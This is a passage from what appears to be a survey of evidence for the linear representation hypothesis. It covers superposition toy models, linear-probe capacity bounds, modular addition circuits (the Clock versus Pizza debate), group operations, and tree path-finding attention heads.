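If every feature needs a direction, a network with many features has to fit them into a limited number of dimensions. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues isolates this problem. The input is a list of $n$ features. Each one is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ compresses the list into $m$ dimensions, and the model tries to recover it:

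$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The loss is the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ for each feature:

$$L = \sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Without the ReLU, the part of the loss that depends on $W$ behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum shrinks when the model represents more features, and the second grows when their directions overlap. In this linear version, representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total loss, and the model represents only the $m$ most important features.

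The ReLU changes this. For example, two equally important features can share one dimension, with the first pointing in the positive direction and the second in the negative, so $W = (1, -1)$ with no bias. The input $(0.8, 0)$ becomes $h = 0.8$, which the model decodes as $(0.8, -0.8)$, and the ReLU turns this into $(0.8, 0)$, matching the input exactly. The input $(0.8, 0.5)$ becomes $h = 0.3$ and comes back as $(0.3, 0)$, which is far from the input. The arrangement therefore fails only when both features are active.

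Let $p = 1 - S$ be the probability that a feature is active. The expected error of this arrangement is $p^2/3$. If the model instead stores the first feature perfectly and always guesses the average for the second, its expected error is $p/3 - p^2/4$. At $p = 0.1$, sharing the dimension gives an error of 0.003, about a ninth of the 0.031 from storing only the first feature. When both features are always active, sharing gives four times the error. The two errors are equal at $p = 4/7$. Elhage and colleagues saw similarly abrupt switches between strategies when they trained such models and varied sparsity and importance.

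With five features in two dimensions, the model gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and ignored the others when the features were dense. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues then trained models with 400 features and 30 dimensions and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

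$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. The values clustered at particular fractions, each corresponding to a regular shape: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an opposite pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism, a cube with one face twisted. Features that occurred together tended to get orthogonal directions, and those that never occurred together tended to get opposite ones. Elhage and colleagues thought some of this might be too elegant to hold outside their toy model.

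The toy model is limited as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis because it compresses its features with a matrix, which makes its code linear by construction. It shows that gradient descent can find superposition when features are sparse, but it cannot test whether a network that could use a nonlinear code would learn a linear one.

### Storing features and reading them

Garg and colleagues proved a theorem about how many features can fit. They assume that there are $m$ possible features, that at most $k$ are active at once, and that the activation is the sum of the active features' vectors. They ask how many dimensions $d$ a network needs to recover every feature's value with an error below $\varepsilon$.

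If the method of recovery can be anything, classical results from compressed sensing (the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements) give a sufficient number of dimensions that grows as

$$k\log(m/k)$$

If each feature has to be readable with a linear probe, Garg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed $\varepsilon$ that is not too small, the number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as

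$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$$

and that $k^2\log m$ is enough, up to a constant. The cost of linear reading is thus nearly quadratic in the number of active features, while nonlinear decoding has a cost close to linear.

The square comes from interference adding up. If any two directions have a dot product below $\mu$, then $k$ active features can disturb a reading by up to $k\mu$, so $\mu$ has to be at most $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions in $d$ dimensions have typical overlaps of about $1/\sqrt d$, and pushing these down to $\varepsilon/k$ takes a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2/\varepsilon^2$. From the proof one can work out that a suitable set of directions exists whenever

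$$d \ge \frac{4k^2\ln m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For a million features, five of them active, and an error below 0.5, this gives about 5,500 dimensions. Squaring the number of features to a trillion only doubles that. With a million features, allowing ten to be active instead of five quadruples the dimensions to about 22,100, whereas the compressed-sensing expression slightly less than doubles.

Garg and colleagues show that nearly the same lower bound holds for yes-or-no features if a probe only has to put each one on the correct side of a threshold. They also show that adding a bias and an increasing activation function, such as a ReLU, does not help. This qualifies the argument from architecture, because Elhage and colleagues treated a linearly stored feature as one that the next layer can select in a single step. A network can store features linearly but so densely that the next layer needs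 a more complicated procedure to read them.

The formula guarantees little for the small transformers in this literature. With the 128 dimensions of the tree model and an error of 0.5, it guarantees nearly 3,000 readable features if one is active at a time. With two active at a time, it guarantees only seven, far fewer than the 128 that would fit at right angles. Better arrangements than random ones may exist, but fitting many more features than dimensions depends on very few being active at once. A Sudoku model may not need to do this. All 243 facts of the form "this row, column or box already contains this digit" would fit at right angles in the 576 dimensions of the model that Kniazev and Fijalkow studied.

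Garg and colleagues also show that overlapping directions do not always interfere. Suppose one feature adds $(1, 0)$ and another adds $(1, 1)$. The probes $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$ respectively read the two features perfectly, although the features' vectors are only 45 degrees apart. Each feature's probe has to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' vectors, but the vectors don't have to be nearly orthogonal to each other. If all the vectors and probes have length close to 1, however, the features' vectors can overlap only slightly.

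### Computing with overlapping features

A circuit has to compute with features as well as store them. A layer with a thousand neurons applies a thousand probes, however many features the previous layer has stored. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni and colleagues studied whether a layer can compute more new features than it has neurons. In their test case, the universal AND, the layer receives $m$ yes-or-no inputs, only a few of which are on, and has to compute for every pair whether both are on.

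Sparsity makes this possible because the network can use the same weights for unrelated calculations, as *Compressed Computation* (2025) explains. For example, suppose each neuron is connected to a random 5% of 1,000 inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. A neuron then outputs 1 if exactly two of its inputs are on. The average output of the neurons connected to both $i$ and $j$ indicates whether both of those inputs are on. If three inputs are on in total, the average is about 1.05 when $i$ and $j$ are among them and about 0.1 when only one of them is. With 20,000 neurons, each pair has about 50 neurons to average over, so a linear function of the neurons can read approximate answers for all 499,500 pairs.

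There is a floor to how far this can go. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of problems, computing $m'$ output features takes a number of neurons that grows at least as

$$\sqrt{m'\log m'}$$

while merely storing them can take a number that grows only as $\log m'$. For a million features, and leaving out constants, these come to roughly 3,700 and 14. A circuit that computes many things therefore needs far more room than one that only passes them along.

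### Transformers built by hand

Linear codes can be enough for a complete algorithm, since people have built transformers that use nothing else. Tracr, a compiler DeepMind researchers released in 2023, translates programs in a small language called RASP into transformer weights. It gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others, with one dimension per possible value or a single dimension for a number.

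*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for grammars that build sentences in a fixed number of levels, from words to phrases to larger phrases, without recursion. The transformer it constructs works upwards from the words, with attention heads gathering the parts of a phrase and MLPs determining which symbol those parts form. For example, a neuron can check a three-part rule by adding three inputs that are each 0 or 1 and subtracting 2, so that it is active only if all three parts are present. The number of layers grows in proportion to the number of levels in the grammar, and the number of neurons grows with the square of the number of rules.

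Nandakumar and colleagues present this result as theoretical support for the linear representation hypothesis. It rules out the objection that hierarchical structure is too complicated for linear codes. But the result involves no training. They chose orthogonal directions for the symbols and fixed the attention patterns by position, so what a head attends to never depends on the words.

An existence proof of this kind shows that some setting of the weights solves the task with linear features. Other settings may solve it differently, and the proof does not show which one gradient descent will reach. In the truth model at $\rho = 1$, the linear solution existed, but training did not reach it once attention could learn. Capacity bounds have a similar gap, because they require every feature to be readable on every sparse input, while a trained network only has to do well on the inputs it usually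 gets. Both the bounds and the toy model also take the list of features as given. In modular addition, for example, one can write down weights that give each number its own dimension and look up the answer for every pair, but someone has to examine a trained transformer's weights to find out whether it does anything similar.

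## Modular addition, the circuit read most fully from weights

In modular addition, the sum of $a$ and $b$ modulo $n$ is the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $n$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, five hours after 9 it is 2, because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. Researchers have followed this computation through small transformers from the embedding to the logits, largely by reading the weight matrices. They still disagree about one intermediate step, which determines where in the network the answer becomes linearly readable.

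### The network and its task

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. Its input is three tokens, $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and it predicts the sum at the equals sign. It has a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and no normalisation. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 passes, with weight decay, which pushes all weights towards zero.

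The network soon fitted its training pairs but did badly on the other 70% of pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on these unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, which a lookup table of the training pairs could not have achieved. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking, and the study set out to explain it.

### Circles and the Clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the embedding matrix, which splits a list of 113 values into waves of different frequencies. Only six frequencies had a significant share, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At each frequency $f$ the embedding places a number $a$ on a circle:

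$$E_a = (\cos\theta_a, \sin\theta_a), \qquad \theta_a = \frac{2\pi f a}{n}$$

With $f = 1$, the numbers go around the circle in order, as on a clock face. With $f = 14$ and $n = 113$, each number is 14/113 of a turn past the previous one.

Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles, and the standard trigonometric identities do this:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$
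$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

Both identities multiply a coordinate of $a$ by a coordinate of $b$, which no linear step can do. Once the network has these two values, the rest is linear. It gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f(a+b-c)}{n}\right) = \cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)\cos\theta_c + \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)\sin\theta_c$$

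which has its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the Clock algorithm. In the 12-hour example with $f = 1$, the number 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 420, or 60 after a full turn, and the number at 60 degrees is 2.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. At $f = 14$, a candidate 8 too high scores 0.998, because 8 steps cover 112/113 of a turn. At $f = 35$, the same candidate scores −0.990. When the scores from all five frequencies are added, the correct answer has a much higher total than any other candidate.

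### Evidence from weights and ablations

The MLP's output matrix and the unembedding together form one matrix that converts the 512 neuron activations to 113 logits. Nanda and colleagues found that ten directions in neuron space, two for each frequency, reproduce this matrix with a remainder of under 0.55% of its norm. When they projected the activations onto each direction, the result was close to a multiple of $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)$ or $\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)$, which explained between 93% and 98% of the variance.

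To test whether the network depends on these values, they removed or replaced parts of it and measured the loss. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with fitted waves and products of waves at one frequency | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in $a+b$ within the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
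| Keep only the ten directions of the MLP activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Remove all parts of the logits outside the five frequencies | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing what counts as noise under this account improved the network, while removing what counts as signal made it perform worse than uniform guessing. Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, showed the same pattern. Each used three or four frequencies, though the frequencies differed between networks.

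Part of this result follows from the architecture. In a one-layer network that makes almost no use of the connection around the MLP, the logits are a linear function of the neurons. If such a network gets every answer right, the answer must be linearly readable from the neurons, whatever algorithm the network uses. The architecture did not guarantee that ten directions would be enough, or that they would carry waves in $a+b$.

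The ablations also do not show how the neurons obtain these waves. Nanda and colleagues thought that attention did some of the multiplying, since a head multiplies what it copies by its attention weights. They found this multiplication in two of the four heads, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two heads vary their attention in opposite ways and copy almost the same thing, so together they just add the embeddings of $a$ and $b$.

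### Adding the vectors instead

Zhong and colleagues asked what happens when attention cannot multiply. They trained a transformer on addition modulo 59 with fixed, equal attention to every token, so the MLP received only a plain sum of the embeddings. The network still learned the task and still placed the numbers on circles. Adding two points on a circle as vectors gives

$$E_a + E_b = 2\cos\!\left(\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\; \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\right)$$

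The sum points along half the total angle, and its length depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

On the 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2, 9 is the point $(0, -1)$ and 5 is $(-0.87, 0.5)$. Adding these vectors gives $(-0.87, -0.5)$, which has length 1 and lies at 210 degrees, half their total angle of 420 degrees. For 1 + 1, which also equals 2, the vector sum has length 2 and lies in the opposite direction, at 30 degrees. The directions can be opposite because the answer fixes the total angle only up to whole turns, and half of a whole turn is 180 degrees. The vector sums for all pairs that add up to 2 therefore lie on one line through the origin, at 30 and 210 degrees. The regions closest to each answer's line look like pairs of opposite pizza slices, so Zhong and colleagues named the method the Pizza algorithm.

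The method fails when $a$ and $b$ are opposite each other, which on the 12-hour clock means they differ by 6. The vectors for 10 + 4, 9 + 3 and 8 + 2 all cancel to zero, although the answers are 2, 0 and 10. With an odd $n$, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the sums for nearly opposite numbers are so short that they are hard to tell apart.

To get from the line to the answer, the network has to treat the two opposite halves of the line alike, and an absolute value does this. Let $(x, y)$ be half of the vector sum. In the simplest version that Zhong and colleagues derive, the MLP computes

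$$\alpha = |x| - |y|, \qquad \beta = \frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt 2}$$

For 9 + 5 this gives $(0.18, 0.35)$, and for 1 + 1 it gives $(0.37, 0.71)$. Both points now lie in the same direction, at about 63 degrees, and the nearest candidate is 2 at 60 degrees. Each absolute value needs only two neurons, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The circuits in the trained networks were similar but more complicated. The score for candidate $c$ is then approximately

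$$\left|\cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right|\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f(a+b-c)}{n}\right)$$

The Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that shrinks to zero as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues tested for this factor by keeping only one circle of the embedding. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula explained 75%. Accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at particular values of $a-b$. Keeping three circles raised accuracy to 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In a network with ordinary attention, accuracy with one circle did not depend on $a-b$, and three circles gave 100%.

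They also trained networks between these two extremes, mixing learned and fixed attention in varying proportions. As the share of learned attention grew, the algorithm changed quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and in wider networks this change came at a higher share.

### Why a probe cannot read the answer before the MLP

The vector sum is a simple case in which an activation contains nearly everything needed for the answer but no linear probe can find it. Take all the pairs with the same answer $c$. As $a$ runs through all $n$ numbers, $b = c - a$ runs through all of them too, so

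$$\sum_{a}\big(E_a + E_{c-a}\big) = \sum_a E_a + \sum_b E_b = 0$$

because evenly spaced points on a circle cancel. The vectors for every answer therefore average to zero.

A linear probe's score is $w\cdot h + k$, where $h$ is the activation, so its average over the pairs with any given answer is $k$. No linear probe can pick out the answer 2, because it would need a positive score for every pair that adds up to 2, which requires $k > 0$, and a score of zero or less for every other pair, which requires $k \le 0$. A linear probe fails on XOR for the same reason. Over all pairs, linear regression explains none of the variance in any quantity that depends only on the answer.

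With any embedding, not just a circular one, the average vector for every answer is twice the average embedding. The same obstacle arises whenever an activation is a function of one input plus a function of the other. Ravfogel and colleagues encountered this obstacle in their model of truth, which added a subject term to an attribute term.

The network stores the inputs linearly, since $a$ contributes the same vector whatever $b$ is. But the vectors for $a$ and $b$ lie in the same plane, and the best linear estimate of $\cos\theta_a$ from their sum explains only half its variance. In Garg and colleagues' terms, the inputs are linearly represented but not fully linearly accessible.

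Zhong and colleagues found that their fixed-attention network partly got around this problem with extra circles at twice the frequency of the main ones. Doubling the frequency and then halving the angle gives the total angle $\theta_a+\theta_b$, so a linear step can score the answers directly. But the sign of the score depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. With the sign the network used, the score is right for nearly opposite pairs, where the main circles fail, and wrong for pairs close together. The vectors for all pairs with the same answer still average to zero. The extra circles had little influence on the final predictions.

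Learned attention can break the rule. Suppose a head gives $a$ a share $g$ of its attention and $b$ the rest. Apart from a linear map, it then outputs

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b) + (g-\tfrac12)(E_a-E_b)$$

If $g - \tfrac12$ is proportional to $\cos\theta_a - \cos\theta_b$, the second coordinate of the last term contains a multiple of $\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)$. The attention weights in the original network have roughly this form, so part of the answer is linearly readable before the MLP. The Clock and the Pizza differ in whether the trained network relies on this.

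When the inputs are combined by a plain vector sum, the MLP has to do all the computation. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how it does this in a network with 512 neurons and no attention, on addition modulo 23. Each neuron's input weights form a wave at one frequency with some phase $\phi$, and its output weights form one at the same frequency with phase $2\phi$. The phases of neurons that share a frequency are spread almost evenly around the circle.

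The reason for the doubled phase is easiest to see with an activation function that squares its input, which He and colleagues used for their theory. The neuron computes

$$\big(\cos(\theta_a+\phi)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi)\big)^2$$

and the square contains the term $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b+2\phi)$, a wave in the answer shifted by twice the phase. Multiplying by the output weight $\cos(\theta_c+2\phi)$ and averaging over all phases leaves

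$$\tfrac12\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c) + \tfrac14\cos(2\theta_a-\theta_c) + \tfrac14\cos(2\theta_b-\theta_c)$$

Summed over all frequencies, this gives the right answer a peak twice as high as those for the wrong answers $2a$ and $2b$. He et al. call the network's output a flawed indicator function. Each neuron's signal is noisy, but the even spread of phases cancels the noise, and a fixed direction across the neurons recovers the answer.

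### Do trained networks use the Clock at all?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that networks with ordinary attention form the same vector sum as those with fixed attention. They build on McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, who found that the input to most first-layer neurons, before the ReLU, is close to a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$:

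$$N(a,b) = \cos(\theta_a+\phi^L)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi^R)$$

The theorem of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concerns all the neurons with one frequency, taken together. If every neuron has the same phase for both inputs, $\phi^L = \phi^R = \phi$, its input is

$$(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)\sin\phi$$

The neurons' inputs depend only on the two numbers in brackets, the coordinates of the vector sum, however many neurons there are. The table of all neuron inputs for all pairs therefore has rank 2, and the points form a disc. If the two phases vary independently, the inputs depend on four numbers: $\cos\theta_a$, $\sin\theta_a$, $\cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_b$. The table then has rank 4, and the points form a torus, with one circle for each input. Adding the two circles coordinate by coordinate maps the torus onto the disc.

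They tested this on addition modulo 59. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and examined one frequency in each. In both, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed a disc. In a network without attention, whose MLP received the two embeddings side by side, the points formed a torus, with four dimensions each accounting for about 25% of the variance. They then trained 703 networks of each type. With both learned and fixed attention, neurons tended to respond most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were equal or close, which suggests equal phases. The difference between the two distributions was statistically significant but small. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

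Much of the older evidence fits this conclusion. Nanda and colleagues found products of waves in the neurons' outputs, after the ReLU, whereas the newer study looked at the inputs, and a neuron can turn a sum into something close to a product. In the original network, the attention heads that multiply covered only two of the five frequencies, so the other three (14, 41 and 42) appear to reach the MLP as vector sums. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) fixed the attention weights at one third for each token in networks that add modulo 113. With standard normalisation, these networks reached 100% test accuracy from every random starting point, without the usual delay, so the task does not need attention that multiplies.

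Other evidence is harder to reconcile with the Clock. The theorem can't count against it, because the theorem assumes a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, which never contains the wave in $a+b$ that the Clock needs. The case against the Clock therefore rests on measurements of 703 networks of each type. These networks had twice as many neurons as the original network and far weaker weight decay, and they were trained on 90% of all pairs instead of 30%.

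The original network does not match the plain Pizza formula either. If its neurons had no biases, their outputs would grow in proportion to the length of the vector sum. A pure wave in $a+b$ could then explain at most $8/\pi^2$, or 81%, of the variance along each of the ten directions, but Nanda and colleagues measured 93% to 98%. The two heads that multiply might account for the excess at frequencies 35 and 52, but the biases or something else must account for it at the other three.

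Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, moved the same network's inputs continuously within each frequency's plane and measured how the MLP's contribution to the logits at that frequency responded. The Clock amounts to multiplying complex numbers, and ideal multiplication turns a tiny circle of inputs into a tiny circle of outputs. In the trained network, the circles became ellipses, with a median ratio of length to width between 1.9 and 2.6 depending on the frequency. At between 1% and 21% of the points, the map also reversed orientation, like a mirror.

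On their scale of distortion, ideal multiplication scores 0, and the network's medians were between 0.30 and 0.45. A calculation gives exactly 1/3 for an ideal Pizza map, whose ellipses are twice as long as they are wide, so the medians are closer to the Pizza than to the Clock. At frequency 14, all the points with reversed orientation lay on or next to the line where the two inputs are opposite, which is the Pizza's blind spot. But a network that squared the vector sum would also score 0, so distortion alone cannot show which method a network uses. Distortion also had almost no correlation with how far the correct answer's logit exceeded the others. The network only has to be right at the 113 points on each circle, and its behaviour between them seems to matter little.

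The survey by Barez and colleagues still describes the learned algorithm as trigonometric identities. This description fits the network's output, on which all these accounts agree, but leaves open which layer does the multiplying. On balance, the vector sum seems to be the main input to the MLP even in networks with learned attention, though attention may also contribute at certain frequencies.

### Deeper networks and the number of circles

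Networks with more layers test linearity better, because nothing forces the answer to be linearly readable before the final step. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers with up to four layers and found that many neurons after the first layer receive waves in $a+b$ as well as waves in $a$ and $b$. A neuron's input is a linear function of the residual stream, so the answer must already be partly represented linearly there. MLPs without attention gave no such evidence, since McCracken and colleagues could replace the inputs of neurons in every layer with waves in $a$ and $b$ alone and keep 100% accuracy.

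McCracken and colleagues describe the algorithm as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, for example, a number's remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 determine it modulo 91. In the network, each frequency narrows the answer down to numbers that lie close together on its circle, and combining several frequencies leaves only one. The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of $n$. For $n = 113$, their theorem implies that four randomly chosen frequencies will, at least half the time, score the right answer above every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. Trained networks use about four. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trained embedding instead learn all of the roughly $n/2$ frequencies, and the researchers do not know why.

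### Multiplication and permutations

In modular multiplication, the choice of labels can hide a linear code. Earlier studies had reported that networks trained on this task use all frequencies, with no sparse structure. Nguyen (2026) found in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that the numbers were in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3, starting with exponent 0, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. If each number is labelled with its exponent, called its discrete logarithm, then multiplying two numbers means adding their labels modulo 6. For example, 2 has label 2 and 4 has label 4. Their labels add up to 6, which wraps around to 0, the label of 1. This matches the direct calculation, since 2 × 4 = 8, which is 1 modulo 7.

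Nguyen trained the same architecture as Nanda and colleagues on multiplication modulo 113, leaving out zero. With the numbers in their usual order, the embedding had no key frequencies, and none of the 512 neurons had over 85% of its energy at one frequency. After the numbers were reordered by their discrete logarithms, the embedding had four key frequencies and 496 neurons passed the 85% threshold. The same mechanism appeared for ten different primes and, for 113, from about 80% of random starting points. The evidence comes from structure in the weights and activations and doesn't include ablations like those for addition.

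One of the four frequencies, 56, is half the length of the cycle. Its wave is +1 when the logarithm is even and −1 when it is odd, so this feature needs only one direction instead of a circle. Its value for the product is the XOR of its values for the two inputs.

Multiplication and addition are commutative, so adding the two embeddings loses nothing. Composing permutations is not commutative, so a plain sum of embeddings could not distinguish doing $a$ before $b$ from doing $b$ before $a$. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed generalising the circle to such tasks by assigning each element $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$, such that composing elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices, $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations of a circle.

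A network with one hidden layer, trained on the 120 permutations of five objects, used 17 of a possible 120 dimensions for its embeddings. That is exactly enough for one kind of 4 × 4 matrix and a single number, the permutation's sign. A linear map recovered $\rho(ab)$, the matrix for the product of permutations $a$ and $b$, from the neurons with an error below $10^{-8}$. In the neurons that handle the 4 × 4 matrices, $\rho(ab)$ accounted for only 11% of the variance, against 77% for $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$. Yet removing $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ made no difference, while removing the 4 × 4 matrix of the product raised the loss from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to 7.55. A feature's share of the variance can therefore be a poor guide to how much the network uses it.

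*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gave a different account of networks trained on permutations, in which the neurons respond to cosets, such as the set of all permutations that send the first object to third place. McCracken and colleagues regard this as refuting the claim that networks generally multiply matrices. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a third circuit and supported it with formal proofs about the trained networks.

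The dispute is about how the neurons compute the product, and it matters less for linearity. Whether a permutation sends the first object to third place is a linear function of the entries of its 4 × 4 matrix, plus a constant. If either the matrix entries or such facts about position can be read linearly from an activation, so can the other.

### Verdict on each version of the hypothesis

Modular addition supports the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some features linearly. Researchers know the algorithm well enough to name the features in advance, and they can read those features from fixed directions. Removing those directions makes the network fail.

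If the strong version requires every feature to be one-dimensional, it fails. Each number lies on several circles, and each circle needs a plane, as with the circle of weekdays in language models. The coordinates $\cos\theta_a$ and $\sin\theta_a$ are each one-dimensional, but they aren't independent features, because either determines the other up to its sign. The choice of axes is also arbitrary, since any rotation would work equally well. Only special cases, such as a permutation's sign or frequency 56, fit on a single direction.

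The strong version does much better if features may occupy a plane or a larger subspace. The inputs have linear codes in the embedding, and the answer has one after the MLP. The vector sum between these two stages is open to dispute. The stronger interpretation is that it contains only the two inputs, since it is only the sum of their codes, and that the answer is not yet a feature because the network has not computed it. A critic could object that the sum already encodes the answer nonlinearly, as the angle of a line, and that the MLP then uses this angle. Saying that the network has not yet computed the answer could also explain away almost any failed probe, so this argument is convincing only where researchers know from the weights what the next layer does.

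A further complication is that, in the Pizza algorithm, the length of the answer's vector depends on how far apart the inputs are. A longer vector therefore makes the answer easier to distinguish, rather than indicating that the answer is present to a greater degree.

All of this applies only to networks that use circles. By a strict test of the embedding, Zhong and colleagues found that only 34% of their successful one-layer transformers used circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of those networks to future work. Peaks in a Fourier transform would not show whether those networks represent numbers linearly, because such peaks do not guarantee that a linear probe can read the number.

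## Path finding in trees, a circuit traced through attention heads

Finding a path through a tree mostly involves looking things up, such as which edge ends at a given node and where that edge begins, rather than computing a new value, as addition requires. Attention heads can do much of this by copying information through an output-value matrix, which is linear. We should therefore expect linear codes in such circuits, and finding one is weaker evidence for the linear representation hypothesis than finding one after several nonlinear steps.

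### Induction heads

The simplest circuit of this kind completes a repeated pattern. If a text contains the token A followed by B, and A then appears again, the circuit raises the probability of B. Elhage and colleagues found it in a two-layer transformer without MLPs, where it consists of two heads. The first-layer head attends from each position to the previous one and copies that token, so the position of B also holds information about A. The second-layer head, called an induction head, matches the current A with this copied information, attends to the position of B and copies B to the output.

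Let $e_j$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$ and $M$ the output-value matrix of the first head. Position $j$ then holds roughly $e_j + Me_{j-1}$, and the score with which the current position $i$ attends to it contains the term

$$(W_Q e_i)\cdot(W_K M e_{j-1})$$

The circuit works if this term is large whenever the tokens at $i$ and $j-1$ are the same. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the trained matrices and found that they mostly match each token with itself, though they judged this by the eigenvalues, which are an imperfect measure. The output-value matrices of the induction heads mostly raise the logit of the token they copy. The heads also continued repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help.

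Because this network has no MLPs, it has no choice about storing copied tokens linearly.

### Climbing a tree one level per layer

Brinkmann and colleagues trained their six-layer model on binary trees with 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's edges, then the goal, which is always a leaf, and then the root. The model must output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. It could not have memorised the answers, since their formula gives about $2 \times 10^{20}$ labelled trees of this size.

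A path down from the root can branch, but every node has only one parent, so the path up from the goal involves no choices. The network works upwards, and it has to do so before it outputs the first node. Take a small tree with the edges 1→6, 1→3, 3→8 and 8→5, where the root is 1 and the goal is 5. At the final position of the prompt, the heads do the following:

| Layer | The head attends to | It copies |
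|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal | 5 |
| 2 | The edge that ends at 5 | 8 |
| 3 | The edge that ends at 8 | 3 |

The parent of 3 is the current node, 1, so the network outputs 3 as the next step. It then climbs from 5 again to get the next step, 8, and finally outputs 5.

The head in the first layer also copies the first token of each edge into the position of the second, so the position of 5 in the edge 8→5 also holds 8. This makes the later steps possible. The heads that climb the tree, called deduction heads, match on the edge's own second token, 5, and copy out the 8 that the first layer put there, whereas an induction head matches on the copied token. The position therefore has to hold 8 and 5 in a form that lets one matrix respond to the 5 and another to the 8. Brinkmann and colleagues' input format makes this easier because it gives every node two tokens, one for when it begins an edge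 and one for when it ends one.

Linear codes are enough for this kind of climbing up a tree. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a one-layer transformer that outputs the path from goal to root one node per step, assuming that the nodes' vectors are linearly independent. The trained model has room for such vectors, since storing any of 16 nodes at each of six levels takes at most 96 directions, and its 128 dimensions can hold that many at right angles to each other.

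### Longer paths

Six layers allow five steps upwards, but a path in these trees can have up to 15 edges. For longer paths, the network also climbs from other starting nodes and stores the results at spare positions, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. Some are commas between edges, and others are tokens whose information the first head has already copied elsewhere. At these positions, the climbing starts before the goal appears in the prompt, and the starting node depends mainly on the position. For example, the register at position 36 usually starts from node 6, unless node 6 is a leaf or has not appeared yet.

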